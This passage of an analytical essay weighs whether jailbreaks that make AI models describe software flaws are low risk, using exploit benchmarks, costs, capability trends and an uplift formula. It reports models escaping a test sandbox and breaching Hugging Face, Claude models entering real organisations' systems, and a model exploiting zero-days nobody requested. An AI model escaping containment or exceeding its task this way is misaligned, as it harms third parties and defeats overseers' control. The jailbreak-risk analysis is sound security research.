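Even the best agent failed on more than 80% of the flaws, although it had a file that triggered each one and faced weakened defences. This is good evidence for premise 1, but the evidence on premise 2 is more mixed because the two strongest models' successful attempts were short, averaging less than an hour.

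Both models exploited flaws in V8 at about the same rate as flaws in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview exploited 20.5% of the V8 flaws and 20.6% of those in ordinary programs, while GPT-5.5 exploited 14.6% and 13.7%. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, but the raw counts fit that description better than the rates do. The Linux kernel was much harder for Mythos Preview, at 6.2%, and a little harder for GPT-5.5, at 11.4%.

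The judge's verdict greatly affects the totals. Mythos Preview obtained the secret on 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 210, but in many of them the agent used a flaw other than the one it was given, often a more useful one it found nearby while studying the first. These cases rightly don't count when measuring how far a particular description is from an exploit, but an attacker who wants to get into the program wouldn't care which flaw worked. A description can be valuable simply because it tells an agent which part of the code to look at.

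### What the mitigations stop

Mitigations that users already have removed most of the successes. With them on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes remained (29%), as did 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 (18%) and 3 of GPT-5.4's 54. None remained for the four weakest models. The mitigations also widened the relative gap between the stronger models. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off, and 15 times as many with them on.

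A jailbreak of a weak model is less worrying if the model can exploit a flaw only on a target without its normal defences, because that exploit poses little threat to people who run ordinary, defended copies. This reassurance does not extend to a model like Mythos Preview. With the defences on, 17 of its 38 exploits for V8 (45%) still worked, compared with 23% of those for ordinary programs.

With mitigations on, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym (17 of 185). Several differences between the tests could contribute to this gap. ExploitBench agents had the patch and three attempts. Its flaws also came from a public list of V8 exploits, according to Cheng and colleagues, whereas many of ExploitGym's came from automated testing, which tends to find crashes that are less useful to an attacker. A model's success rate on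 V8 flaws therefore means little without knowing how the flaws were chosen.

### Why the percentages can mislead

The success rates can understate ability, mainly because nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 898 flaws are exploitable. At least 239 are exploitable with mitigations off, since at least one agent exploited each of them during the experiments, which included some longer runs. Mythos Preview's 157 successes therefore amount to somewhere between 17.5% of the exploitable flaws, if all 898 are exploitable, and 66%, if only those 239 are.

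The two-hour limit also lowered the strongest agent's score. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 levelled off within the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours and reached no clear plateau. Having only one attempt per flaw and no specialised exploitation tools also kept scores down. Mythos Preview exploited 56 flaws that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 such flaws, so an attacker who used both would do better than either score suggests.

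Some failures were not due to a lack of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable early and stopped trying. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 declined 23, even though the researchers had arranged for the developers' external filters to be off (with OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit). A jailbreak that overcomes refusals would turn some of these failures into successes. Both tests give full marks only for code execution, so a flaw that lets an attacker steal passwords from memory without running any code would count as a failure in ExploitGym.

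In other respects the tests make the attacker's job look easier than it is. They use only confirmed flaws. ExploitGym also supplies the triggering input, and ExploitBench supplies the patch, which often includes a test that triggers the flaw. An attacker who gets a description of an unpatched flaw from a jailbroken model has neither. The agents also know exactly which version of the program they face and can restart it after a failed attempt, while an attacker may have to guess the version and may get only one try. Lee and Brumley explicitly leave out the work of making an exploit reliable across versions and getting it past security software, and they warn against reading their scores as a rate of real attacks.

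The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these old flaws, as with the known ones in Amazon's experiment. Lee and Brumley's randomised checks stop an agent from copying an old exploit that depends on fixed addresses, but the agent can still reuse the general approach. The researchers think agents did draw on what they had learned in training, much as human experts draw on what they remember.

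Even an accurate success rate per flaw can make the risk look too low, because an attacker can try many flaws and needs only one to work. Suppose an attacker gets 20 descriptions from a jailbroken model and each has a 5% chance of leading to an exploit, which is Mythos Preview's rate in ExploitGym with mitigations on. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Independence is doubtful, since flaws in one program sit behind the same defences. Even so, the argument that most flaws never become exploits is weaker for a jailbreak that yields hundreds of descriptions than for one that yields a single description.

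### Scores since May 2026

The results above date from May 2026, and newer models do much better. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each of the 41 ExploitBench flaws and got full exploits in 222 of 410 runs (54%). Mythos Preview was credited with a flaw if any one of several attempts succeeded. The Mythos 5.1 figure is higher even though it averages over every attempt, which is a harder standard.

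OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI explains that the figure on the public leaderboard is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model reached, so a model with 70% may have exploited far fewer than 70% of the flaws. A score of 100% includes code execution on all 41 flaws.

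OpenAI was worried that Astra might have learned about these flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently, between June and August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra's score fell to 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on its work.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% doesn't prove that Astra had remembered the older flaws. Some of the new ones may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, as OpenAI acknowledges, and they may also be harder. But 39.0% is the better guide to what Astra could do with a newly described V8 flaw, and new flaws matter most to people who haven't yet installed the patch. During the same test, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

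OpenAI reports ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Mythos 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Opus 5. The best score in May was 17.5%. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI tested its own models without a time limit, and Anthropic now describes a slightly smaller set of 869 flaws. These differences are too small to explain why the best score more than doubled in about four months.

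Models have improved at finding flaws and at exploiting them at different speeds. In Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, named after the Google service from which it takes its programs, a model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find one and then get as far as it can towards control of the program, starting from roughly 830 places in 228 projects. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were practically equal at finding flaws, causing at least a memory-related crash in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials respectively, but they took control of the program's execution on 17, 13 and 4 targets. Anthropic had seen the same pattern when it released Opus 5, which had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them.

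This is the clearest recent support for premise 1. Even the best of the three models went from a starting point to full control on only about 2% of targets, and how well a model found flaws did not predict how well it exploited them. Skill at finding flaws is therefore weak evidence that a jailbroken model can exploit them.

A test on Firefox suggests nearly the opposite. Anthropic gave models 50 groups of crashes from one version of the browser and had them develop an exploit, without the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%), Mythos 5 in 221 (88.4%) and Opus 5 in 131 (52.4%). In a similar Anthropic experiment earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 produced two exploits in several hundred tries.

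The two results are compatible. Each Firefox trial began from one group of crashes, but the model could survey the rest and pick whichever looked most promising, so it needed only one crash to be exploitable. An attacker with a long list of flaws in one program is in much the same position, except that the program will usually have its defences turned on.

Those defences don't stop the strongest models either. In tests led by security experts, with production safeguards removed, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also used flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full administrator access. OpenAI concluded that Astra could develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

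Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's external safeguards, were far behind in May. GLM-5.1 exploited 4 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, and none with mitigations on. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 all failed to get past V8's sandbox. Those figures are now more than six months old, and the leading closed models improved quickly over the summer, so newer open-weight models may have improved too. The September scores for closed models also predate Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

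### Flaws that need less work

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym deal mainly with flaws that corrupt memory, rather than simpler kinds such as a password left in a program's code. Lee and Brumley describe exploiting a web application as essentially a single step, in which the attacker either gets the data or doesn't. Low scores on V8 are therefore no reason to worry less about a jailbreak that yields descriptions of website flaws.

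Once a model finds a flaw in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money, it may need little further work to exploit it. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026, later than anything in the models' training data. The model had to find the flaw and then steal the money in a simulation, with eight tries at each contract. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, stealing a simulated $35 million. The sample is small, and every contract in it was known to be exploitable. Even so, it makes little sense to call a jailbreak low risk because the model only found flaws in code like this and did not exploit them.

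### How often attackers exploit published flaws

Only a small share of published vulnerabilities, usually estimated at a few per cent, ever turn up in observed attacks. That alone doesn't show that a description of one more flaw is of little use to an attacker.

The share of vulnerabilities that appear in attacks partly reflects difficulty, since a flaw that nobody can exploit will never be used, but it also depends on what attackers want. A criminal who can already break into thousands of firms through one unpatched document viewer has no reason to develop an exploit for a second viewer that hardly anyone uses. Many published vulnerabilities are in obscure products or would gain an attacker little, and nobody may ever have tried to exploit them. The 78.9% of CVE entries for which Dang and colleagues found no public demonstration likewise include some flaws that are hard to demonstrate and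 others that are simply uninteresting.

The count is also incomplete because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed, traced to a particular flaw and reported. An attacker who uses an exploit against only a few targets may avoid all three.

ExploitGym's success rates come closer to measuring difficulty than the historical share of flaws seen in attacks does, because the agents had to try every flaw, interesting or not. They measure how likely an attempt is to succeed, while the historical share also depends on how often anyone tries. An attempt used to take a skilled person days or weeks, so attackers were selective. If an agent can make the attempt instead, attackers can try flaws they would once have ignored, and the share of flaws seen in attacks could rise without any flaw becoming easier to exploit.

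The historical share is also an average over all published flaws, but an attacker who jailbreaks a model to get into a particular firm will ask about the software that firm runs. The firm's document viewer, for example, may be among the few programs that attackers have always found worth the effort to exploit.

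## Whether attackers can cover the remaining distance by other means

An attacker who gets a description of a flaw from one model doesn't have to get the exploit from the same model. Premise 3, that the attacker cannot get the remaining work done cheaply elsewhere, therefore depends on what else the attacker could use, and tests of the jailbroken model alone cannot settle it.

The objection to relying on this premise is that a description is harmless only while the ability to turn it into an exploit stays scarce. An attacker might know or hire an exploit developer, or use a second model with weaker safeguards or none. The attacker can also keep the description until a company releases a more capable model. If any of these sources supplies the missing step, a jailbreak that looked minor will have contributed to a real attack.

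The objection is limited because a second model that can exploit a described flaw may also be able to find it. The attacker would then not have needed the jailbreak, and the argument from availability would apply. The objection matters most when the jailbroken model finds flaws that the attacker's other helpers would miss but could exploit once given a description.

Human experts are often attackers of this kind. A government agency that employs exploit developers already has the rare skill in premise 2, but its developers have limited time to read code, and a good vulnerability description saves some of it. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that a skilled attacker could finish the partial work from an agent's failed attempt in ExploitGym. The distance between a description and an exploit never gave much protection against such attackers. But models may now be able to turn descriptions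 into exploits for attackers who have no exploit developers.

### What an exploit costs

ExploitGym gives a rough price. In May 2026 GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost about $23 each and took 50 minutes on average. But an attacker can't know beforehand which attempts will succeed and has to pay for the failures too. The average attempt, successful or not, cost $34.55, and 120 of the 898 attempts produced an exploit, so each exploit really cost

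$34.55 × 898 ÷ 120 ≈ $259.

The same calculation gives about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues published no costs for Mythos Preview.

These prices are for targets with some of their defences turned off. Only 21 of GPT-5.5's exploits still worked with standard mitigations on, which raises the price to roughly $1,500 per exploit. That is well below Google's $10,000 reward for a V8 exploit, although only 3 of the 21 were for V8. An attacker can also improve the odds against a particular program by letting an agent run longer, since Mythos Preview kept producing exploits well past the usual two-hour limit.

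The prices also leave out the cost of getting past safeguards, because the models' external filters were off. An attacker whose jailbreak yields only descriptions would need either a different jailbreak to get exploits from GPT-5.5 or a model without such filters. The one open-weight model in ExploitGym, GLM-5.1, produced four exploits at about $1,400 each, and none of them worked with mitigations on. In May, then, exploits were cheap only with unrestricted access to a leading model.

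### How fast the models are improving

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before models stop completing it reliably. It estimates, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. Over a year, task length would multiply by about 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take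 an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited how much text a model could process per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Still, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Lyptus Research, a safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI has since become more pessimistic about how long defenders have. In December it reported that it had repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no evidence of a slowdown, according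 to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI's tasks are self-contained and cover several skills besides exploit writing, so a doubling in task length doesn't mean twice as many exploits. The trend is more useful as a warning of how soon a judgment of low risk can go out of date. If an expert needs 16 hours to turn a description into an exploit, and the best models can reliably do four-hour tasks, two doublings would close the gap. At AISI's February rate, that would take a little over nine months.

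### When models without safeguards catch up

The attacker also needs a model that will do the work. Open-weight models are the obvious candidates, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it.

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models with older closed models. The stronger was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On short, self-contained tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

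For exploit writing, such progress did not yet justify the title of Tom Uren's June 2026 Lawfare column, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Opus 4.6 had exploited very few of ExploitGym's flaws, and none with mitigations on. If GLM-5.2 was about as capable, it would have been little help to an attacker with a description of a memory flaw in a well-defended program.

The lag matters more for models at the level of Mythos Preview, which appeared in April. A lag of four to seven months would put a matching open-weight model between August and November 2026. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models this capable would be widely available within six to twelve months, making exploit development "increasingly commoditized". AISI is more cautious and warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large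 jump. The next major open-weight model, Kimi K3, came out in July, too early to test either the projection from the lag or Cheng and colleagues' prediction. It was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the latest closed models, according to Aspen Digital's account of a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

Outsiders may also gain access to a model that is kept private. In April, Anthropic investigated a report that a small group from an online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced the model's limited release (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). The group reportedly did not use it for hacking.

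### What a beginner can get from a model

In 2025, the security company Forescout tested 50 models to see whether inexperienced attackers could use them to find and exploit flaws. Of these, 55% failed at basic searches for flaws and 93% failed to develop exploits. Only three helped produce a reliable exploit, and they needed a lot of guidance from the researcher.

In 2026 Forescout gave the same four tasks to eight newer models, this time as agents that could run programs themselves. All eight found the flaws in both search tasks. Four wrote a working exploit in the easier of the two exploit tasks, and two of those also did so in the harder one. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the four that failed the easier task, refused to try.

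Forescout's failure rates for exploit writing, 93% at first and 50% a year later, are not directly comparable. It picked the eight later models from among the best performers, while the original 50 included many weak ones, and switching to agents made the tasks easier. The exploit tasks also come from a public practice hacking game, so they are far simpler than attacks on a modern browser. Forescout sells an AI security product and benefits when customers worry about AI attacks. Still, the results show that a beginner with a 2026 model can exploit a simple flaw in an undefended program without knowing how.

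Forescout also had the models search an old version of OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. Three of the eight found a real, serious flaw in at least one of five attempts, and every model reported at least one false alarm. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, had completed both exploit tasks but reported only false alarms in OpenNDS. A stronger model could give a model like this the reliable description of a flaw that it failed to produce itself, which is the situation the objection describes. Forescout didn't test whether Kimi K2.5 could exploit the real OpenNDS flaws if it were told about them, and the practice tasks are weak evidence that it could.

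### How long a description stays useful

Waiting for a better model works only if the flaw is still there when the model arrives. For a zero-day, that depends on when someone else finds and reports it. For a known vulnerability, attackers have until the target installs the patch, and they have been getting faster at exploiting such flaws.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The more recent industry reports that Shakevsky and colleagues cite give times in hours. These figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers chose to exploit, so they don't mean that every published flaw has an exploit within hours. They can also look shorter if they include flaws that attackers were already using before disclosure.

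ExploitGym's timings make the figures plausible, though. When GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually needed about an hour, so a firm that patches weekly could be exposed for days after an exploit exists. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to put less of their equipment on the open internet and to patch within hours.

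### Evidence from real attacks

Attackers use public models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the Lyptus research, reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to break complex attacks into smaller tasks and to automate 80–90% of their operations. On criminal forums, Forescout found people sharing jailbreaks, selling stolen subscriptions to commercial AI services and recommending open-weight models. Experienced members, who had mostly been sceptical of AI a year earlier, were coaching newcomers in its use.

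None of this shows an attacker using a model to turn a description of a flaw into a new exploit. An espionage campaign can automate most of its work with well-known tools and stolen passwords, and much of the forum discussion concerned phishing and fraud. But the lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because investigators who recover an exploit after an attack may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

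The clearest demonstrations on real systems were accidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a zero-day and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) said the incident showed how capable models had become at complex cyber operations, especially with their safeguards removed. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations by basic means such as weak passwords. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models mostly treated what they found there as part of the exercise.

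These incidents show that models can break into real organisations without a person directing each step. They are much weaker evidence about jailbroken public models, because nobody had jailbroken the models involved, which were running without the outer safeguards that public versions have. Both companies believe those safeguards would have prevented the break-ins, and OpenAI bases this on tests it ran afterwards. Even if both are right, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards would remove that protection, though one that yields only descriptions leaves some of it in place.

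Anthropic's incidents also show that an attacker with no exploit can steal data from an organisation with weak passwords, so the argument from distance doesn't apply in such cases. Two of the three victims didn't notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

### What still stands in the attacker's way

One reply to the objection is that well-defended targets still stop most attempts. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, supports this with results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on current software and devices, with no planted flaws or marked way in. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39% of those rated Hard and none rated Elite, and Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." In one case it took over part of a common browser, but the browser's sandbox was switched off.

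OpenAI's testers got further with the same model, and their results included an exploit that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox. Expert-led testing of a few targets may reveal more of a model's ability than a standard set of challenges does, and the targets were probably different. The reply therefore holds for most attempts on hardened software. That is more reassuring for individual users than for browser makers, because one working exploit can threaten everyone who hasn't updated.

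Another reply is that an exploit is only part of an attack, since an intruder still has to move through the network. This point was stronger before December 2026, when AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had secured with the NCSC's advice. AISI had not planted a way in, as it had in its earlier networks (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9 reports that the median cost of a solution fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

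The models had some advantages in this test. Their safeguards were off, a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and no security staff were watching the network. A company that monitors its systems might have caught them, so the reply is still partly persuasive on this point. In Irregular's tests, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most things but hardly any better at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51%.

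Defenders can also use descriptions to repair software before anyone attacks it. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used AI to help find 75 security issues across more than 130 of its products, far above its usual monthly rate. But an attacker who gets a description from a jailbroken model won't send it to the software's maker, who has to find the same flaw independently, write a patch and get customers to install it. Large suppliers can do this quickly, but many hospital devices and much factory equipment get patches late or never. Forescout names both among the systems least prepared for AI-driven attacks. The NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

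### Where the distance still protects

The difficulty of turning a vulnerability description into a working exploit still gives real protection when the target is hardened and updated quickly, and the attacker has no expert help or unrestricted access to a leading model. Someone with only a mid-2026 open-weight model and a description of a memory flaw in a current browser would probably fail to build a working exploit. This protects a great many users, but it depends on how far open-weight models lag behind leading ones, and AISI's estimate of that lag is now several months old.

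The same browser flaw is more dangerous when an attacker can use a model like Astra without its safeguards. Astra got past a hardened browser's defences in OpenAI's tests, and it can do much of the work that follows a break-in. Fast patching and people who watch the network matter more against this attacker than the difficulty of writing exploits. A state agency with its own exploit developers is in a similar position even without the model.

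For smart contracts, websites with simple flaws, and devices that nobody updates, the distance is short or the attacker has plenty of time to cover it. If the document viewer's maker fixes the picture flaw and the viewer updates itself overnight, a criminal who has only a description of the flaw will probably run out of time. But a clinic that runs an old copy on an unmaintained computer will still have the flaw next year, when the criminal may have a much better model.

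## Marginal uplift and the choice of baseline

A criminal who jailbreaks a model and learns of the picture flaw in the document viewer has gained nothing if another tool would have reported the same flaw. Premise 4 of the case for low risk holds that the attacker could have got the description without the jailbreak. Testing it means comparing what the attacker can achieve with the jailbroken model's output and what the same attacker could achieve without it. The difference is the jailbreak's marginal uplift:

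marginal uplift = result with the jailbreak − result with the baseline alone

The baseline is the tools, other models, public information and skill that the analyst assumes the attacker already has. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that the uplift is close to zero. Two analysts can reach opposite verdicts on the same jailbreak if they assume different attackers, choose different baselines, or measure different outcomes.

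### Whose uplift, and measured how

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder leading to a harmful outcome. Every attacker starts with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise or access to the target, and AI may add some of the missing ones.

A novice who gets a description of the viewer's picture flaw still lacks the exploit, while a criminal group that already pays an exploit developer may have lacked only a flaw to exploit. An expert who would have found the flaw alone in a month saves that month. The expert's uplift is large if the analyst measures time but zero if the analyst measures success, because the expert would have succeeded anyway.

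Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (the ability to attack bigger or better-defended victims). They estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because these factors multiply, expected harm would roughly double if AI raised each by only 20% (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

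Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of nine attack scenarios, compared with an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. That baseline is sensible for measuring AI's overall effect on cybercrime, but using it to judge a single jailbreak in 2026 would overstate the jailbreak's effect by including everything the attacker's other models could do. They also advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, many of which came from a language model simulating security experts.

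AI companies have mostly not specified how much uplift is too much. Several set their danger thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They have no agreed definition of "significant", but Amazon does specify a baseline. Its threshold is material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools" for a moderately skilled attacker. Anthropic made the same kind of comparison when it responded to Amazon's report on Fable 5.

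Most of the companies' thresholds concern low-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. This is a serious gap when judging a jailbreak that yields only descriptions of flaws, as simple arithmetic shows.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how the parts fit together. The number of exploits an attacker can expect is

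findings × share that are real × share of those that are exploitable × chance that this attacker converts one.

Suppose a jailbroken model gives an attacker 100 findings. Half are real, a fifth of the real ones are exploitable, and the attacker has a 5% chance of turning each exploitable flaw into a working exploit. The expected number of exploits is 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5. Without the jailbreak, the attacker could use an ordinary tool that produces 90 findings of the same quality, which gives 0.45. The table shows how the uplift changes with the chance of conversion.

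| Chance of conversion | Exploits with the jailbreak | Exploits with the baseline tool | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 in both cases | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 in both cases | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 with the jailbreak, 0.05 without | 5 | 0.45 | 4.55 |

With conversion at 0.05 in both cases, the jailbreak adds one exploit for every 20 attackers who use it. That may justify calling it minor, although 1,000 such attackers would together gain about 50 exploits, some of them duplicates. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an unsettled question whether to worry about a small gain for many novices or a large gain for one attacker.

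If a freely available model becomes good at writing exploits, conversion might rise to 0.5 for everyone. The jailbroken model's output would be the same as before, but its uplift would be ten times larger because each of its ten extra findings would be ten times as likely to become a working exploit. The argument from availability therefore has to account for the rest of the attacker's work, since a small advantage in finding flaws matters more when exploits are easy to write.

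The same change in conversion rate could also reflect a different attacker. An expert who turns half of all exploitable flaws into working exploits gains ten times as much from the extra findings as someone who turns one in twenty into exploits. Thresholds built around novices suit a jailbreak that writes exploits, as in the table's last row, where the jailbreak supplies a skill that the attacker cannot get elsewhere. They are much less suited to a jailbreak that only finds flaws.

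The example also assumes that the jailbroken model finds every flaw the ordinary tool does. An attacker can use both, so the uplift comes only from flaws the tool misses. If the model's 100 findings include all 90 of the tool's, the attacker gains ten new ones, and at a conversion rate of 0.05 the uplift is 0.5. If the two lists have nothing in common, the attacker gains 100 new findings and the uplift is 5. Establishing premise 4 therefore requires showing that other tools find the same flaws as the jailbroken model, not just about as many.

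Finally, the formula counts every exploit equally, even though one extra exploit for a browser with a billion users matters more than fifty for programs that hardly anyone runs.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it in a draft framework for rating jailbreaks to show how the uplift from the same output changes over time.

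Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, if no other tool or model could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been enormously valuable to an attacker. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so Anthropic rates the jailbreak's capability gain, its term for uplift, at zero, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

In the formula, the jailbreak yields one finding that is certainly real and exploitable. The 2021 baseline had no such finding, so the uplift was the attacker's full chance of converting it into a working exploit. Today the baseline includes the same finding, so the two terms cancel and the uplift is zero.

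Log4Shell is still dangerous even if the measured uplift is zero. A server that nobody has patched since 2021 remains open to attack, but the attacker doesn't need a jailbroken model to learn about the vulnerability.

The baseline for Log4Shell is easy to set because anyone can look the flaw up. For an unpublished flaw, the baseline depends on what other tools would find if pointed at the right program, and an analyst can learn that only by running them. Amazon's researchers planted flaws of this kind in new code.

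Any estimate of uplift also needs a date, since the baseline can change within months. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened test network in December 2026. Assessments of jailbreaks also need to be revisited as the baseline changes.

### Why false alarms reduce uplift

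A false finding cannot become an exploit, so false alarms lower the second term in the formula. They also use up the attacker's time. An attacker who can check 20 findings a week will find ten real flaws if half the findings are real, but only one if one in twenty is.

A novice may be unable to check the flaws a model reports at all. Anthropic's draft framework rates a jailbreak's capability gain lower when only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, because the attacker must then supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. A long list of doubtful flaws is therefore most useful to people who already have the skill to find flaws themselves.

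But this discount shrinks when software can do the checking. For memory flaws, an agent can often try to trigger each reported flaw itself and discard those that fail, as Shakevsky and colleagues' system did. False alarms then use up the attacker's computing time, which is much cheaper than an expert's time.

The baseline tool raises false alarms too, and the jailbroken model's advantage may be that it raises fewer. In the worked example, if only a tenth of the baseline tool's 90 findings were real, its expected exploits would fall from 0.45 to 0.09 and the jailbreak's uplift would rise from 0.05 to 0.41, even though the two lists of findings are nearly the same length.

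### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the same tasks to people with and without AI. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results show what AI adds in general. None of them compared a jailbroken model with the models attackers could already use, which is the comparison needed for premise 4.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of attackers' tasks. The research institute RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted three chains of hacking tasks, each covering an attack from start to finish. Only half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

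The effects of AI on success were mostly too small or uncertain to rule out chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

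AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Half of the participants with AI met refusals from the safeguards, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. A jailbreak that removed the refusals would have saved them some of that effort, so the trial may understate what they could have done with an unrestricted model.

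These results went out of date almost immediately. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas people with 2025 chatbots had mostly failed when given eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that needed no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

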